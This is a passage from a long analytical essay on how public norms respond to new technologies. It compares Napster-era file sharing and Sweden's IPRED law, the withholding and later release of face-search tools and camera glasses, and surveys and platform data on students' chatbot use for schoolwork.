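In June 2000 the Pew Research Center reported that about 13 million Americans, or 14 percent of internet users, had downloaded free music that they did not already own. A few months later, its *Downloading Free Music* estimated that Napster had 11 million users with an average of 140 songs each, or about 1.5 billion files in total. Napster claimed 20 million users. The share of internet users who had ever downloaded music hardly changed between spring and late summer, but people downloaded more often. According to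 ClickZ's *Music Downloads Surpass Retail Purchases*, the number of American adults downloading music on a given day doubled in the six months to February 2001, to more than 6 million.

Universities had to deal with the complaints because they ran the networks students used. *Illegal File Sharing 101* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2008) reports that Illinois State University calculated that a first claim of copyright infringement cost it $76 to process and a second cost $146.

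The software may also have made copying look more common than it was, as Lior Strahilevitz argued in 2003 (cited in Svensson and Larsson, 2012, *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe*). Someone who searched for a song saw many people offering it but not the people who didn't share music. In the toy model of norm feedback, this overestimate of how many others take part would be a positive *d*.

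### What people said about it at the time

In the summer of 2000, 78 percent of downloaders told Pew Research Center that they weren't stealing, and 61 percent said they did not care whether the music was copyrighted. Among all Americans, 40 percent said downloaders were doing nothing wrong, 35 percent said downloaders were stealing, and the rest took no position.

This seems to contradict another poll from that summer, reported in Ipsos' *Napster Users Just Want More Music, Not Necessarily for Free*, in which 54 percent of American adults thought that downloading copyrighted music for free was morally wrong and should be made illegal. The wording probably explains part of the gap. "Stealing" is a harsher charge than "morally wrong", so fewer people will agree with it, and the second poll reminded people that the music was copyrighted.

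These are all personal attitudes. Neither poll's published results include what people thought others approved of, so they can't show whether downloaders misjudged other people's attitudes.

By spring 2003 the share of downloaders who didn't care about copyright had risen from 61 to 67 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Music Downloading, File-sharing and Copyright*. The rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the number of downloaders in the country had grown from 21 to 35 million, and many of those who answered in 2003 had not been downloaders in 2000. The later figure also comes from only about 450 downloaders.

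### A Swedish law that changed behaviour

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Sweden's attempt to reverse the habit of file sharing, ten years after Napster. A law known in Sweden as IPRED, after the European directive behind it, took effect on 1 April 2009. It let copyright holders ask a court to make internet providers identify suspected file sharers. Sharing protected files without permission was already illegal, so the law mainly raised the risk of getting caught.

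Svensson and Larsson, who study the sociology of law at Lund University, surveyed 1,047 internet users aged 15 to 25 in January and February 2009, and another 1,047 in October. They drew both samples at random from a commercial panel whose members answer online questionnaires for a small fee. They chose different people the second time in case answering the first survey had influenced anyone's beliefs.

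To measure social pressure, they asked about nine kinds of people, including the respondent's mother, partner, friends, neighbours, and teachers or bosses. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each of these people thought they should not download protected music and films. They also rated how much that person's opinion mattered to them when they decided whether to download. The first rating is a perceived injunctive norm, measured separately for each kind of person. If *n* is the average of the first rating and *m* the average of the second, then

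norm strength = *n* × *m* / 7.

The result reaches 7 only if everyone seems to disapprove as strongly as possible and respondents care as much as possible. Svensson and Larsson treat a result below 1 as no norm.

| | Before the law | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Never share files | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Share files more than once a week | 32.2% | 18.9% |
| Perceived disapproval (*n*) | 1.92 | 2.27 |
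| How much others' opinions matter (*m*) | 2.39 | 2.56 |
| Norm strength, from the two averages | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Think file sharing is wrong merely because it is illegal | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Swedish internet traffic fell by almost 40 percent on the day the law took effect, which suggests that many file sharers did stop, at least for a while. Young people may also have become less willing to admit to file sharing once the risk had gone up. Those who stopped did so before they had much to fear in practice, because internet providers challenged the law in court and copyright holders were waiting for the outcome.

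Svensson and Larsson conclude that the law frightened some people into stopping but left social norms unaffected. The claim about norms is too strong. Perceived disapproval rose for all nine kinds of people, though Svensson and Larsson call the rise statistically insignificant (p = 0.135). A t-test gives exactly that figure when it treats the nine averages in each survey as separate observations, which ignores the thousand or so people behind each average. Perceived disapproval by mothers rose by 0.53 points. Even if respondents' answers had varied as widely as a seven-point scale allows, that rise would be more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

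The law may still not have caused the rise. The second sample was a year younger on average, and the biggest increases were for mothers and fathers, whose disapproval probably matters more to a teenager living at home. The study also had no comparison group, such as young people in a neighbouring country that kept its old rules. The month the law took effect, a Swedish court also sentenced four men linked to The Pirate Bay, a well-known file-sharing site, to a year in prison.

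Even so, social pressure was too weak to explain why so many people stopped. People who never shared files reported a norm strength of 1.04. In an earlier study with the same method, Svensson measured 3.76 for the norm against speeding and 4.80 for the norm against drunk driving.

The drop in file sharing also lasted. The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012) described it as momentary, but reported that 61 percent of Swedes aged 15 to 25 shared files in January 2012. That was the same share as in October 2009 and well below the 78 percent before the law. Marcin de Kaminski, a researcher on the Lund project, gave a similar account in TorrentFreak's *File-Sharing Prospers Despite Tougher Laws*. Svensson told The Local that the law still had no support in the public's sense of justice. So behaviour can stay changed for almost three years while most people still reject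 the reason for the change.

### Stating the law and enforcing it

An experiment with 240 American undergraduates suggests why the law by itself had so little influence on opinion. In *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, Feldman and Nadler (2005) tested which features of copyright law changed what students saw as the consensus about file sharing. A control group got no extra information, while other students read a university policy saying that unauthorised sharing was illegal. Some versions of the policy added a moral appeal, a plan to post offenders' names on a website, or a formal penalty such as suspension.

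Both kinds of penalty changed students' perceptions, but the policy alone and the moral appeal did not. Many students probably already knew that file sharing was illegal, so they learned nothing new from the policy, and students may even take an unenforced rule as a sign that the university doesn't mind much. The 2015 marriage ruling, by contrast, settled an open question.

The effect of the penalties is harder to interpret because students were partly predicting how other students would behave. A student might expect the threat of suspension to reduce file sharing simply because others would be afraid, even if it didn't change what anyone considered right.

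Other experiments found that penalties could strengthen the norm they were meant to weaken. Copyright Evidence's *Depoorter and Vanneste (2006)*, a catalogue entry on one such study, reports that stricter enforcement strengthened experienced users' opposition to copyright, and that they downloaded more whenever enforcement paused. People who had never shared files did not react this way, but news of enforcement strengthened their belief that others were downloading. Another entry, *Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011)*, reports that students facing severe sanctions planned to download more than those facing moderate ones. These are stated plans, though, and the Swedish figures suggest that many young people comply when the risk looks real.

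### What reduced copying later

The American record industry first sued Napster and won, and the service shut down in 2001. A court could stop Napster because every search ran through the company's servers. Newer programs such as Gnutella had no central server to switch off, and millions of people moved to these and other services. Pew Research Center found that 29 percent of internet users had downloaded music in spring 2003, the same share as in April 2001.

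After Napster closed, some users told Pew they had assumed that any service still running must be legal, since Napster had been illegal. Removing one tool can unintentionally lead people to think the remaining ones are approved.

In 2003 the industry began to pursue individual users, and by late July it had sent internet providers nearly 1,000 subpoenas for users' names. In April 2004 the Pew Internet Project reported that close to 6 million people, a third of all former downloaders, said they had stopped because of the lawsuits. A 2003 survey by the research firm Jupiter found that 17 percent of online adults had cut back on file sharing for fear of legal trouble. InternetNews cited this as evidence that users cared little about the law, but fewer than a third of online adults downloaded music at all. If the 17 percent refers to all online adults, it is a large share of those who could have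 cut back.

Paid streaming is the usual explanation for why the fight over music copying died down. It is plausible, because in 2000, 52 percent of downloaders told Ipsos that they would pay a small fee, such as 50 cents a song. In Sweden, internet traffic returned to roughly its old level within a year of the 2009 law, and Svensson and Larsson attribute much of the recovery to streaming services such as Spotify and YouTube.

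However, the share of young Swedes who shared files did not fall further between 2009 and 2012, when streaming was well established. This may be because the surveys covered films as well as music, so someone who had moved to Spotify for songs but still downloaded films counted as a file sharer. The surveys therefore can't show how far streaming replaced music copying.

They give even less reason to think that people came to see copying as wrong. A cheap, convenient service can reduce copying without changing attitudes, because it removes the reason to copy. If that happened, copying should return when subscriptions become expensive or when people need several to get what they want. If the norm had changed, most people would pay more or go without.

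### Did Napster create the norm or reveal it?

Long before Napster, most Americans thought private copying was acceptable. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, surveyed 1,501 people aged ten and over in autumn 1988. Four in ten had taped recorded music in the past year. Both those who taped and those who didn't thought it acceptable to copy music for themselves or a friend, but condemned selling the copies. Quirk's *Music enthusiast or lawbreaker?* reports that only 11 percent of people in the same survey found it unacceptable to copy one's own records for one's own use, while 76 percent objected to taping for profit.

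On this reading, Napster changed almost nobody's mind. People had believed for years that copying was harmless as long as no money changed hands, and in 1999 copying on a large scale became easy. That ease would explain the rise in copying, and the opinions that pollsters recorded in 2000 would be old ones applied to a new technology.

The 1988 survey supports this only up to a point. Its published results cover copying for one's own use, for friends and for sale, and Napster fell somewhere between the last two. Napster users didn't charge, but they offered their entire collections to millions of strangers, rather than taping one copy of an album for a friend.

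People do seem to make such distinctions. Researchers writing at Infojustice asked respondents whether different kinds of copying and sharing were "reasonable", and found that most did not treat "theft" and "not theft" as simple opposites. Americans in 2000 were also much less tolerant of downloading than the 1988 respondents were of taping, though the questions differed too much for an exact comparison. If they had seen Napster as one more way to tape an album for a friend, more than 40 percent would probably have said that downloaders were doing nothing wrong.

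A third possibility fits the evidence better than either simple reading. People already accepted copying music among friends, and Napster users extended that norm to strangers, perhaps because downloading felt equally private and no money changed hands. The old norm made downloading easy to excuse. Seeing millions of others do it may have made it seem more acceptable still, though nobody has shown this effect for file sharing.

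In the closest thing to a test, Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of people under 30 who were not yet online but wanted to be said that downloading music was no crime, compared with 22 percent of offline people over 30. The young people were offline, so they can't have been excusing their own downloads. But Napster was widely covered in the news by summer 2000, and many of them had friends who used it, so they could have picked up the norm without using Napster themselves.

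To tell these readings apart, researchers would need a survey from before June 1999 that asked about giving free copies to strangers, and a later one that asked the same question. Ideally, the surveys would cover both universities that blocked Napster and universities that allowed it. The surveys described here include no such data, because the American polls began when Napster was already famous and the Swedish polls began ten years later.

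### What carries over to AI tools

Even a survey from before an AI tool's release is little use as a baseline unless its questions cover the exact practice. The 1988 taping survey could not cover file sharing on Napster, which did not exist yet. Students who accept a roommate correcting their essay might not accept a chatbot writing it.

An AI company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, as the court's decision in effect switched off Napster, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Even when a company can withdraw a feature, the music case suggests that users who have grown used to it will look for it elsewhere, and that some of them will assume that whatever is still available is permitted.

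Legal substitutes will help in fewer cases with AI than with music. Spotify could replace much illegal copying because downloaders wanted the music, and a licensed copy sounds the same as an unlicensed one. A student who wants a finished essay in ten minutes will not be satisfied with a chatbot that only asks helpful questions. No licensed service can supply a sexual image of someone who has not agreed to it, so preventing such images requires other measures, such as safeguards and laws against sexual deepfakes.

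The biggest difference is who gets hurt. File sharers took from record companies and musicians they would never meet, and each extra copy cost any one of them very little. People could even doubt that there was any harm. The industry blamed piracy for a 25 percent fall in CD sales since 1999, while others pointed to a weak economy, higher prices and fewer new releases. The copyright disputes over Sora, OpenAI's video generator, are the most similar to file sharing. Cheating with a chatbot is also fairly similar, since it is hard to identify a particular classmate who is harmed.

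When someone shares a fake nude of a classmate, everyone in the group chat knows the victim. Deutchman and colleagues found that people's own moral judgments of a harmful act became slightly harsher when they heard it was common, so wide use may not make fake nudes seem acceptable as it did with copying music. Wide use is more likely to have that effect when the victim is a stranger, because the user never has to see how the picture harms her.

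## Face recognition search and camera glasses

By 2011 Google had built software that could identify strangers from a photograph, and had decided not to release it. Facebook later built similar software and also withheld it. Unlike Napster's makers, who released their tool and left the courts to respond, the companies best placed to release face search chose not to. Smaller companies released it anyway. The case can therefore show how much one company's restraint achieves when others don't share it, and whether people come to accept a practice once somebody offers it.

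Face search starts with an AI model that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. Two pictures of the same person produce similar faceprints. The software compares a new faceprint with every one in a database and returns the closest matches, often with a name or a link to the page where each picture appeared. According to the digital rights group EFF, the software Meta built for its camera glasses uses faceprints of 2,048 numbers.

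Identifying a stranger is much harder for face recognition software than unlocking a phone, because a phone only has to compare one face with its owner's. If the software confuses two different people once in every billion comparisons, a search through 3 billion pictures would turn up about three wrong matches, and a search through 30 billion about thirty. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more people who look similar.

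### What Google and Facebook held back

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011 and then its executive chairman, discussed the decision several times. In 2010 Google was only postponing the launch of face recognition. Critics had warned that the technology would help stalkers and fraudsters, and Schmidt promised careful planning and review, according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. Google had recently angered users of its social network Buzz by publishing lists of the people they emailed most.

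By May 2011, Schmidt had told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He told an audience in Minnesota that the system had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photos of that person were online, the Star Tribune reported.

Schmidt's reasons were partly ethical and partly commercial. One was concern about what a dictator might do with the technology, as the journalist Kashmir Hill recalls in Allyn's radio report *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*. Another was that popularising it might lead governments to pass overly broad laws, according to *Schmidt: No Facial Recognition for Google* (2011), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Schmidt also called the technology's accuracy "very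 concerning", probably meaning that it was becoming too good, since Marketplace's *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met* (2011) reports that Schmidt had described huge advances in the same speech.

By 2017 Facebook had a head-worn prototype that could have reminded wearers of a colleague's name or an acquaintance's children, but six years later the company had still not released it, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (2023). IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities* reports that in 2021 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that identifying people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that wide access needed a public debate. The company also considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses that year but dropped it over technical problems and ethical concerns,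 according to a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026).

In November 2021 Facebook went further and shut down the system that recognised users' friends in photos. It deleted the faceprints of more than a billion people, according to PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021). The company cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules, TechCentral's *Facebook will shut down facial recognition system* (2021) reports.

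Lawsuits may explain Facebook's decision at least as well as ethics. Facebook settled one case under an Illinois biometric data law for $650 million, according to EFF, and a later settlement in Texas brought the total to about $2 billion. Facebook also said it would keep exploring face recognition for future devices, according to AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system*. Legal costs explain less about Google, which had stopped a decade before Facebook and in 2018 still declined to sell general-purpose face recognition through its cloud business, as Bloomberg's *Google's Cloud Unit Won't Sell a Type of Facial Recognition Tech* reports.

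In Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), Hill says the companies had all agreed that nobody should build an app that identifies strangers from a picture. That agreement would be close to an injunctive norm, but it would only have bound companies that cared what the others thought.

### Smaller companies went ahead

A Russian company was the first to release the kind of face search that other companies had held back. In May 2016, Fortune (2016) described its app, which let people photograph a stranger on a bus and find out who it was. The company promoted the app as a way to send friend requests to attractive strangers, and men were already using it to track women.

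Clearview AI, an American start-up, sold face search to the police. It copied pictures from Facebook, Instagram, Venmo, LinkedIn and other sites without asking the people in them. Hill told EFF that the company had 3 billion faces when she first wrote about it in January 2020, and later had 30 billion. Facebook had withheld a face search tool, but the photographs needed for one were still public on its site, so anyone who could copy them and train a good enough model could build such a tool.

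Clearview preferred to operate in secret. Hill, a reporter, said in a lecture at UVA Law that when police officers ran her photo through the app, the company got an alert and called to tell them not to talk to her. Such secrecy also keeps the public from seeing how common a practice is.

Two hackers in Poland developed PimEyes, a website that offers face search to the public. A user uploads a picture of a face and gets back other pictures of that person, including ones where they were only in the background at a restaurant or concert.

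In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to a pair of Meta's glasses. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, a program detected faces in the stream, and a search of websites and voter records found the person's name, phone number, address and relatives' names. According to MacRumors' *Students Add Facial Recognition to Meta Smart Glasses to Identify Strangers* (2024), this took a couple of minutes. Ardayfio walked up to one stranger and pretended to know her through an organisation that the search had found. Meta had left face recognition out of its glasses, but the students added it using products anyone could buy. Meta responded by pointing to the small white light that shows when the glasses are recording.

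Large companies were slow to copy Clearview. Facebook deleted its faceprints almost two years after Hill exposed Clearview. Amazon, which had been selling face recognition to police, stopped in 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely in 2021, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition*. In his 2023 report, Allyn says that most observers expected large companies to follow Clearview, because ChatGPT had pushed Google and others to release chatbots they had kept in the laboratory. The exposure of Clearview seems to have strengthened the norm among large companies for a while, much as the abortion ruling made people more aware of public opposition to it. The lawsuits and the 2020 protests over policing also strengthened the norm.

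### Did the public become more accepting?

The available polls don't show that face search became more acceptable after these services appeared. In 2019, before most people had heard of Clearview, 59 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was acceptable for police to use face recognition to look for security threats in public places. Only 15 percent accepted advertisers using it to see how people react to public displays. In late 2021, Pew asked whether widespread police use would be good for society, and 46 percent said yes, 27 percent said no and the rest were unsure. The second question was about a broader practice, so the lower figure doesn't prove that acceptance of police use fell.

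Acceptance also differs by country. A 2019 survey by Genia Kostka and two colleagues, published as *Between security and convenience*, found it highest in China and lowest in Germany, with the United Kingdom and the United States in between. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether acceptance has changed.

None of these questions covers an ordinary person looking up a stranger. People who trust the police with face recognition might be horrified if a man on the train used it on them. Acceptance also depends on the purpose. More than a third of Facebook's daily users, about 640 million people, had opted in to being recognised in photos by the time the company closed the system, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. They had agreed to let the site name them in pictures on a social network, which doesn't make them supporters of PimEyes.

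### Google Glass and its successors

Google withheld face search, but in 2013 it began selling Google Glass, a $1,500 pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny screen, at first only to selected buyers. Bars, cinemas and casinos banned it, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". In 2014 Google publicly advised wearers not to be creepy or rude, and in January 2015 it stopped selling the glasses to consumers. People disliked Glass even though Google had refused to allow apps for face recognition, the feature that worried privacy campaigners most.

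Google Glass was expensive and did little, which may explain its failure as well as any social norm does. But it also looked odd, so people could easily spot wearers and tell them what they thought, and wearers learned within days that many people disapproved.

Manufacturers now try to make camera glasses that nobody can tell from ordinary ones, according to *Smart glasses* (2026), a survey of rules in the G7 countries by the French regulator CNIL. In 2025, EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of the glasses it makes with Meta. In Australia, Kmart sold out of an $89 pair, according to Knowles's *Kmart's Smart Glasses have sold out*. Someone who films strangers with such glasses may never get a dirty look, and so may think that nobody minds.

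The recording light is supposed to prevent that. The Dutch data protection authority tested six models in September and October 2026 and found only one with a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. Five of the six kept recording after testers covered the light, and a sticker was enough to cover it (*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, 2026). The authority did not name the models, so it is unclear whether the results apply to Meta's. It advised consumers not to buy general-purpose camera glasses for now.

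As the glasses spread, institutions began to restrict them. By August 2026, New York State had banned them from its courts, the hacker conference DEF CON had told attendees not to wear them, and the organiser of several British comic conventions had banned them after complaints about secret filming, according to TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?*. Some restrictions have purposes other than privacy. South Korea bans the glasses from exam halls because students used them to cheat, and the US Air Force prohibits wearing them with uniform in the same sentence that prohibits mirrored lenses.

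### Meta tries again

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add a face recognition feature called Name Tag to its glasses, possibly within the year. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered one version that would recognise only people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and another that would recognise anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The second would come much closer to what Schmidt had refused to release, although people familiar with the plans said it would not be a universal search tool.

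An internal document from May 2025 described a plan for Meta to offer the feature first to people at a conference for the blind, then to the general public. Blind people have an obvious use for it, and the head of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support such an offer. The first users the public saw would also have been people whom hardly anybody would criticise. Whether Meta intended this is unclear, but it did expect criticism. The same document proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack the company would be busy with other things. Meta evidently did not believe that a decade of face search had made the practice acceptable.

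On the day the story appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked federal and state regulators to block the plan (EPIC, 2026). More than 70 advocacy groups also urged Meta to drop it. In May, Texas opened an investigation into the glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*.

On 4 June, WIRED reported that as early as January Meta had put much of the code for Name Tag into the app that runs the glasses. More than 50 million phones had the app. Users could not switch the feature on, but EFF reported that when a researcher manually added a face to the app's database, the glasses recognised that person.

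Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, had said before the report that the feature did not exist, and afterwards he called it "purely exploratory", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Meta did not say whether it had planned the removal before the report, and, as EFF noted, it would not say whether Name Tag might return.

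In October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that face recognition in camera glasses poses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces (*Statement on Smart glasses*, 2026). The Australian Greens want to go further and plan to propose a 12-month halt to imports of wearable recording devices, according to Virtual Reality News. That halt would also affect blind people who use the glasses to find their way around, whereas a ban on face recognition alone would still let them do so.

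### From creepy to ordinary

People often call both face search and camera glasses "creepy". In *A Theory of Creepy*, the privacy scholars Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky start from older norms that most people share, such as not peering through a neighbour's window, even if it is open, and not hiring a private detective to investigate a casual date. New technology makes acts like these easy before people have agreed on what is acceptable, so they have to rely on intuition, which differs from person to person.

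On this account, a practice feels creepy while technology is ahead of social norms, and the feeling can fade as people get used to it. For example, many users protested in 2006 when Facebook's News Feed began showing them a running list of their friends' activities, but within a few years it was an accepted part of the site.

*Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that small, repeated intrusions from cameras on doorbells, glasses and watches get people used to being watched, and then resigned to it. The law often protects only the privacy that people expect, so it protects less as their expectations fall. But people can be resigned to the cameras without approving of them. The European regulators suggest that people who think they may be on camera will behave less spontaneously. Someone might stop dancing at parties for that reason and still object to the glasses.

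Google Glass seems to contradict the theory, since two years of exposure made people more hostile to the device. Defenders of the theory could reply that two years and a small number of wearers were not enough. But if they explain every failure to get used to something by saying that people need more time, no evidence could count against the theory.

The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that people get used to a tool when they benefit from it. The people who found News Feed creepy later found it useful themselves. Camera glasses benefit the wearer, and 7 million sales in a year suggest that many wearers have got used to them. The strangers being filmed have no such reason to change their minds, and most can't get used to something they don't notice. When they do notice, they complain, which would explain why sales and bans rose together. More glasses also mean more incidents to complain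 about, so the bans don't prove that attitudes hardened.

Face search also fits this version. It has been available in some form since 2016, mostly to people who use it on others without telling them. Even so, Meta withdrew its code in 2026 within a day of the code being exposed.

Constellation Research's *The Triumphs and Failings of "The Creepy Test"* argues that if "creepy" is the worst thing critics can say about a product, companies can dismiss them as squeamish. The Dutch authority's question of whether a bystander can see the recording light can be answered without relying on anyone's feelings.

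### What the delay achieved

About five years passed between Schmidt's announcement and the Russian app, and almost nine before Hill exposed Clearview. Restraint was only part of the reason for the delay. Google's system failed half the time even under good conditions, while Clearview later had better models and far more photographs. A start-up in 2011 would have struggled to build a tool like Clearview's whatever Google did.

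Lawmakers did little about face recognition in the early years. The Illinois law that cost Facebook so much dates from 2008, before Google's decision. San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of face recognition in 2019, but Hill said in 2023 that there was still no federal law dealing with what Clearview had done. The European Union has banned the untargeted scraping of pictures to build face databases since February 2025, five years after Clearview became famous for it. Lawmakers have little to react to when a product stays in the laboratory. Bosworth wanted a public debate about face recognition, but Clearview and the students' video did more to start one than Meta's unreleased work did.

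The large companies' restraint kept face search inconvenient even after others had released it. PimEyes users have to get a photograph and upload it to a website, and Clearview sells to the police. Neither shows millions of people the names of strangers they pass on the street. This inconvenience kept the practice fairly rare, so most people have had little reason to think that everyone does it.

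But the smaller companies also gave Meta an argument for changing course. When the New York Times asked about Name Tag, Meta replied that "some products already exist in the market". The argument that people could get the same thing elsewhere is weak, because nobody else was selling face recognition in glasses on anything like Meta's scale. If Meta does release Name Tag, its competitors will be able to make the same argument truthfully.

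## ChatGPT in schools and universities

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up, whereas Google and Facebook had kept face search from the public for years. Teachers found out about ChatGPT at the same time as their students. Researchers at Stanford University had already spent years asking high school students about cheating, so unlike the pollsters who studied Napster, they had answers from before the tool existed.

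### Cheating before and after the release

In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Victor Lee, Denise Pope and two colleagues compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools, taken before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Students reported roughly as much cheating after the release as before, although the changes varied by type of cheating. Most students thought schools should not allow a chatbot to write a whole paper or assignment. They were more accepting of using one to get started or to explain a new concept.

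In a follow-up study, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,354 students in six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. They again found that AI had not altered the pattern of cheating, but they described students' views of appropriate use as still evolving. The two findings may be connected, because students who come to see a use of AI as legitimate will stop thinking of it as cheating. AI use can therefore grow a great deal without any rise in reported cheating.

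The researchers tried to limit this problem through the wording of their questions. Lee told Stanford Graduate School of Education that they ask students about particular acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, and never ask point-blank whether they cheat. In the magazine Phi Delta Kappan, Lee, Pope and Sarah Miles give figures for one such act, from surveys by Challenge Success, a nonprofit Pope co-founded. In 2019, between 21 and 30.1 percent of students, depending on the type of school, said they had copied or paraphrased a few sentences from another source without credit in the past month. In 2023 the range was 24.8 to 31.2 percent.

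That question works well for websites and library books but less well for chatbots, because a student who hands in a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote may not think of it as copied from a source. Since winter 2024, Challenge Success has therefore also asked students whether they used a chatbot as an unauthorised aid. This question is better, but there are no answers from before ChatGPT's release to compare with, and what counts as unauthorised depends on each teacher's rules.

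Students can also change how they cheat without cheating more overall. Challenge Success reports in *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (2026) that most kinds of cheating held steady between early 2024 and autumn 2025, but fewer students worked together when told to work alone, slightly fewer copied homework, and slightly more used AI without permission. Toppo (2026) reports in *The End of Homework?* that in a later survey of nearly 30,000 students, 32.7 percent had copied someone's homework in the past month and 32.8 percent had used AI as an unauthorised aid. Pope thinks students are swapping one shortcut for another. The two percentages alone can't confirm this, because the students who copied homework may or may not be the same ones who used AI.

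If Pope is right, ChatGPT changed how students avoid homework but barely changed how willing they are to avoid it. It may also have made cheating harder for classmates to notice, because copying from a friend requires the friend's agreement, whereas a student can use a chatbot alone.

None of these surveys has a comparison group, because every school got ChatGPT on the same day. The years before its release also included a pandemic in which many students took their tests at home. If cheating rose during remote schooling and would have fallen back without ChatGPT, flat cheating rates from 2019 to 2023 could hide an increase due to AI.

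### Time spent on maths problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the reliance on self-report and the lack of a comparison group. It uses records of 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online maths platform. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen, so there is no text to paste.

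This is a difference-in-differences in which word problems play the part of the exposed group and graph problems the unexposed one. For each topic in each quarter of a year, Rismanchian and colleagues modelled the average logarithm of the time students took as

log(time) = topic effect + quarter effect + β × *w* × *t*.

Here *w* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and *t* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for changes over time that affect both kinds of problem alike. For high school students, β was −0.0341, so the time spent on word problems fell by 31.3 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (exp(11 × −0.0341) − 1 = −0.313). The fall was 26.9 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among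 ten-year-olds.

To check whether students had simply become better at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a placement test that colleges give to incoming students, some of them under supervision and some not. Unsupervised students sped up on word problems by 11.6 percent, while supervised students did not speed up. On questions testing whether supervised students had retained earlier material, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by a quarter, which would lower a 70 percent chance of answering correctly to 64 percent.

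Time taken could fall by almost a third if only about one attempt in six were made with a chatbot, so the fall does not mean that a third of students cheat. Suppose that an attempt with a chatbot takes a tenth of the usual time and that everyone else works as before. If *s* is the share of attempts made with a chatbot, the average logarithm of the time taken falls by *s* × ln 10, or about 2.3*s*. The fall among high school students was 0.375, so *s* is about 0.16. This is compatible with a third of students telling Challenge Success that they had used AI without permission at least once in a month.

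The estimate could be too low for the most recent years. Times Higher Education (2026) notes that chatbots began to handle images in May 2024, so students may have been getting help with graph problems too. That would shrink the gap between the two kinds of problem. The article also warns that any study of misuse in 2024 concerns much weaker tools than students have now.

Students may also underreport their AI use. Toppo reports that in an earlier study by Rismanchian, more than half of the undergraduates whom researchers directly observed relying on AI denied having used it. Underreporting does not distort a before-and-after comparison if it stays constant, and Pope may well be right that students answer anonymous questions about copying honestly. But students could not have concealed chatbot use before chatbots existed, so concealing it now would leave the new behavior out of the comparison.

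The time records can't show whether anyone's view of right and wrong changed. Some students who pasted in word problems had teachers who didn't mind, while others knew it was wrong and did it anyway because it was now so easy.

### How quickly use grew

Surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, show the steepest rise in student use. In its 2024 report, 53 percent of UK undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The figure rose to 88 percent in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and 94 percent in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026).

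Part of the first jump may come from changes to the survey. HEPI switched polling companies after the 2024 report and added options to the list of uses each year. A student who ticks any option counts as a user. But the share of students ticking the options that stayed the same also rose. For example, the share who had asked AI to explain a concept went from 36 to 58 percent in that first year.

The share of Americans aged 13 to 17 who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. It was 54 percent in autumn 2025, but by then Pew was asking about any chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The increase after 2024 therefore reflects both a rise in use and a broader question.

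The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam, found that 84 percent of high school students used AI for schoolwork in May 2025, 30 points more than Pew found a few months later. Pew included younger teenagers and asked about chatbots rather than AI tools in general. With gaps this wide between surveys, comparisons make sense only within one survey series that keeps its question the same.

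### Did approval rise as well?

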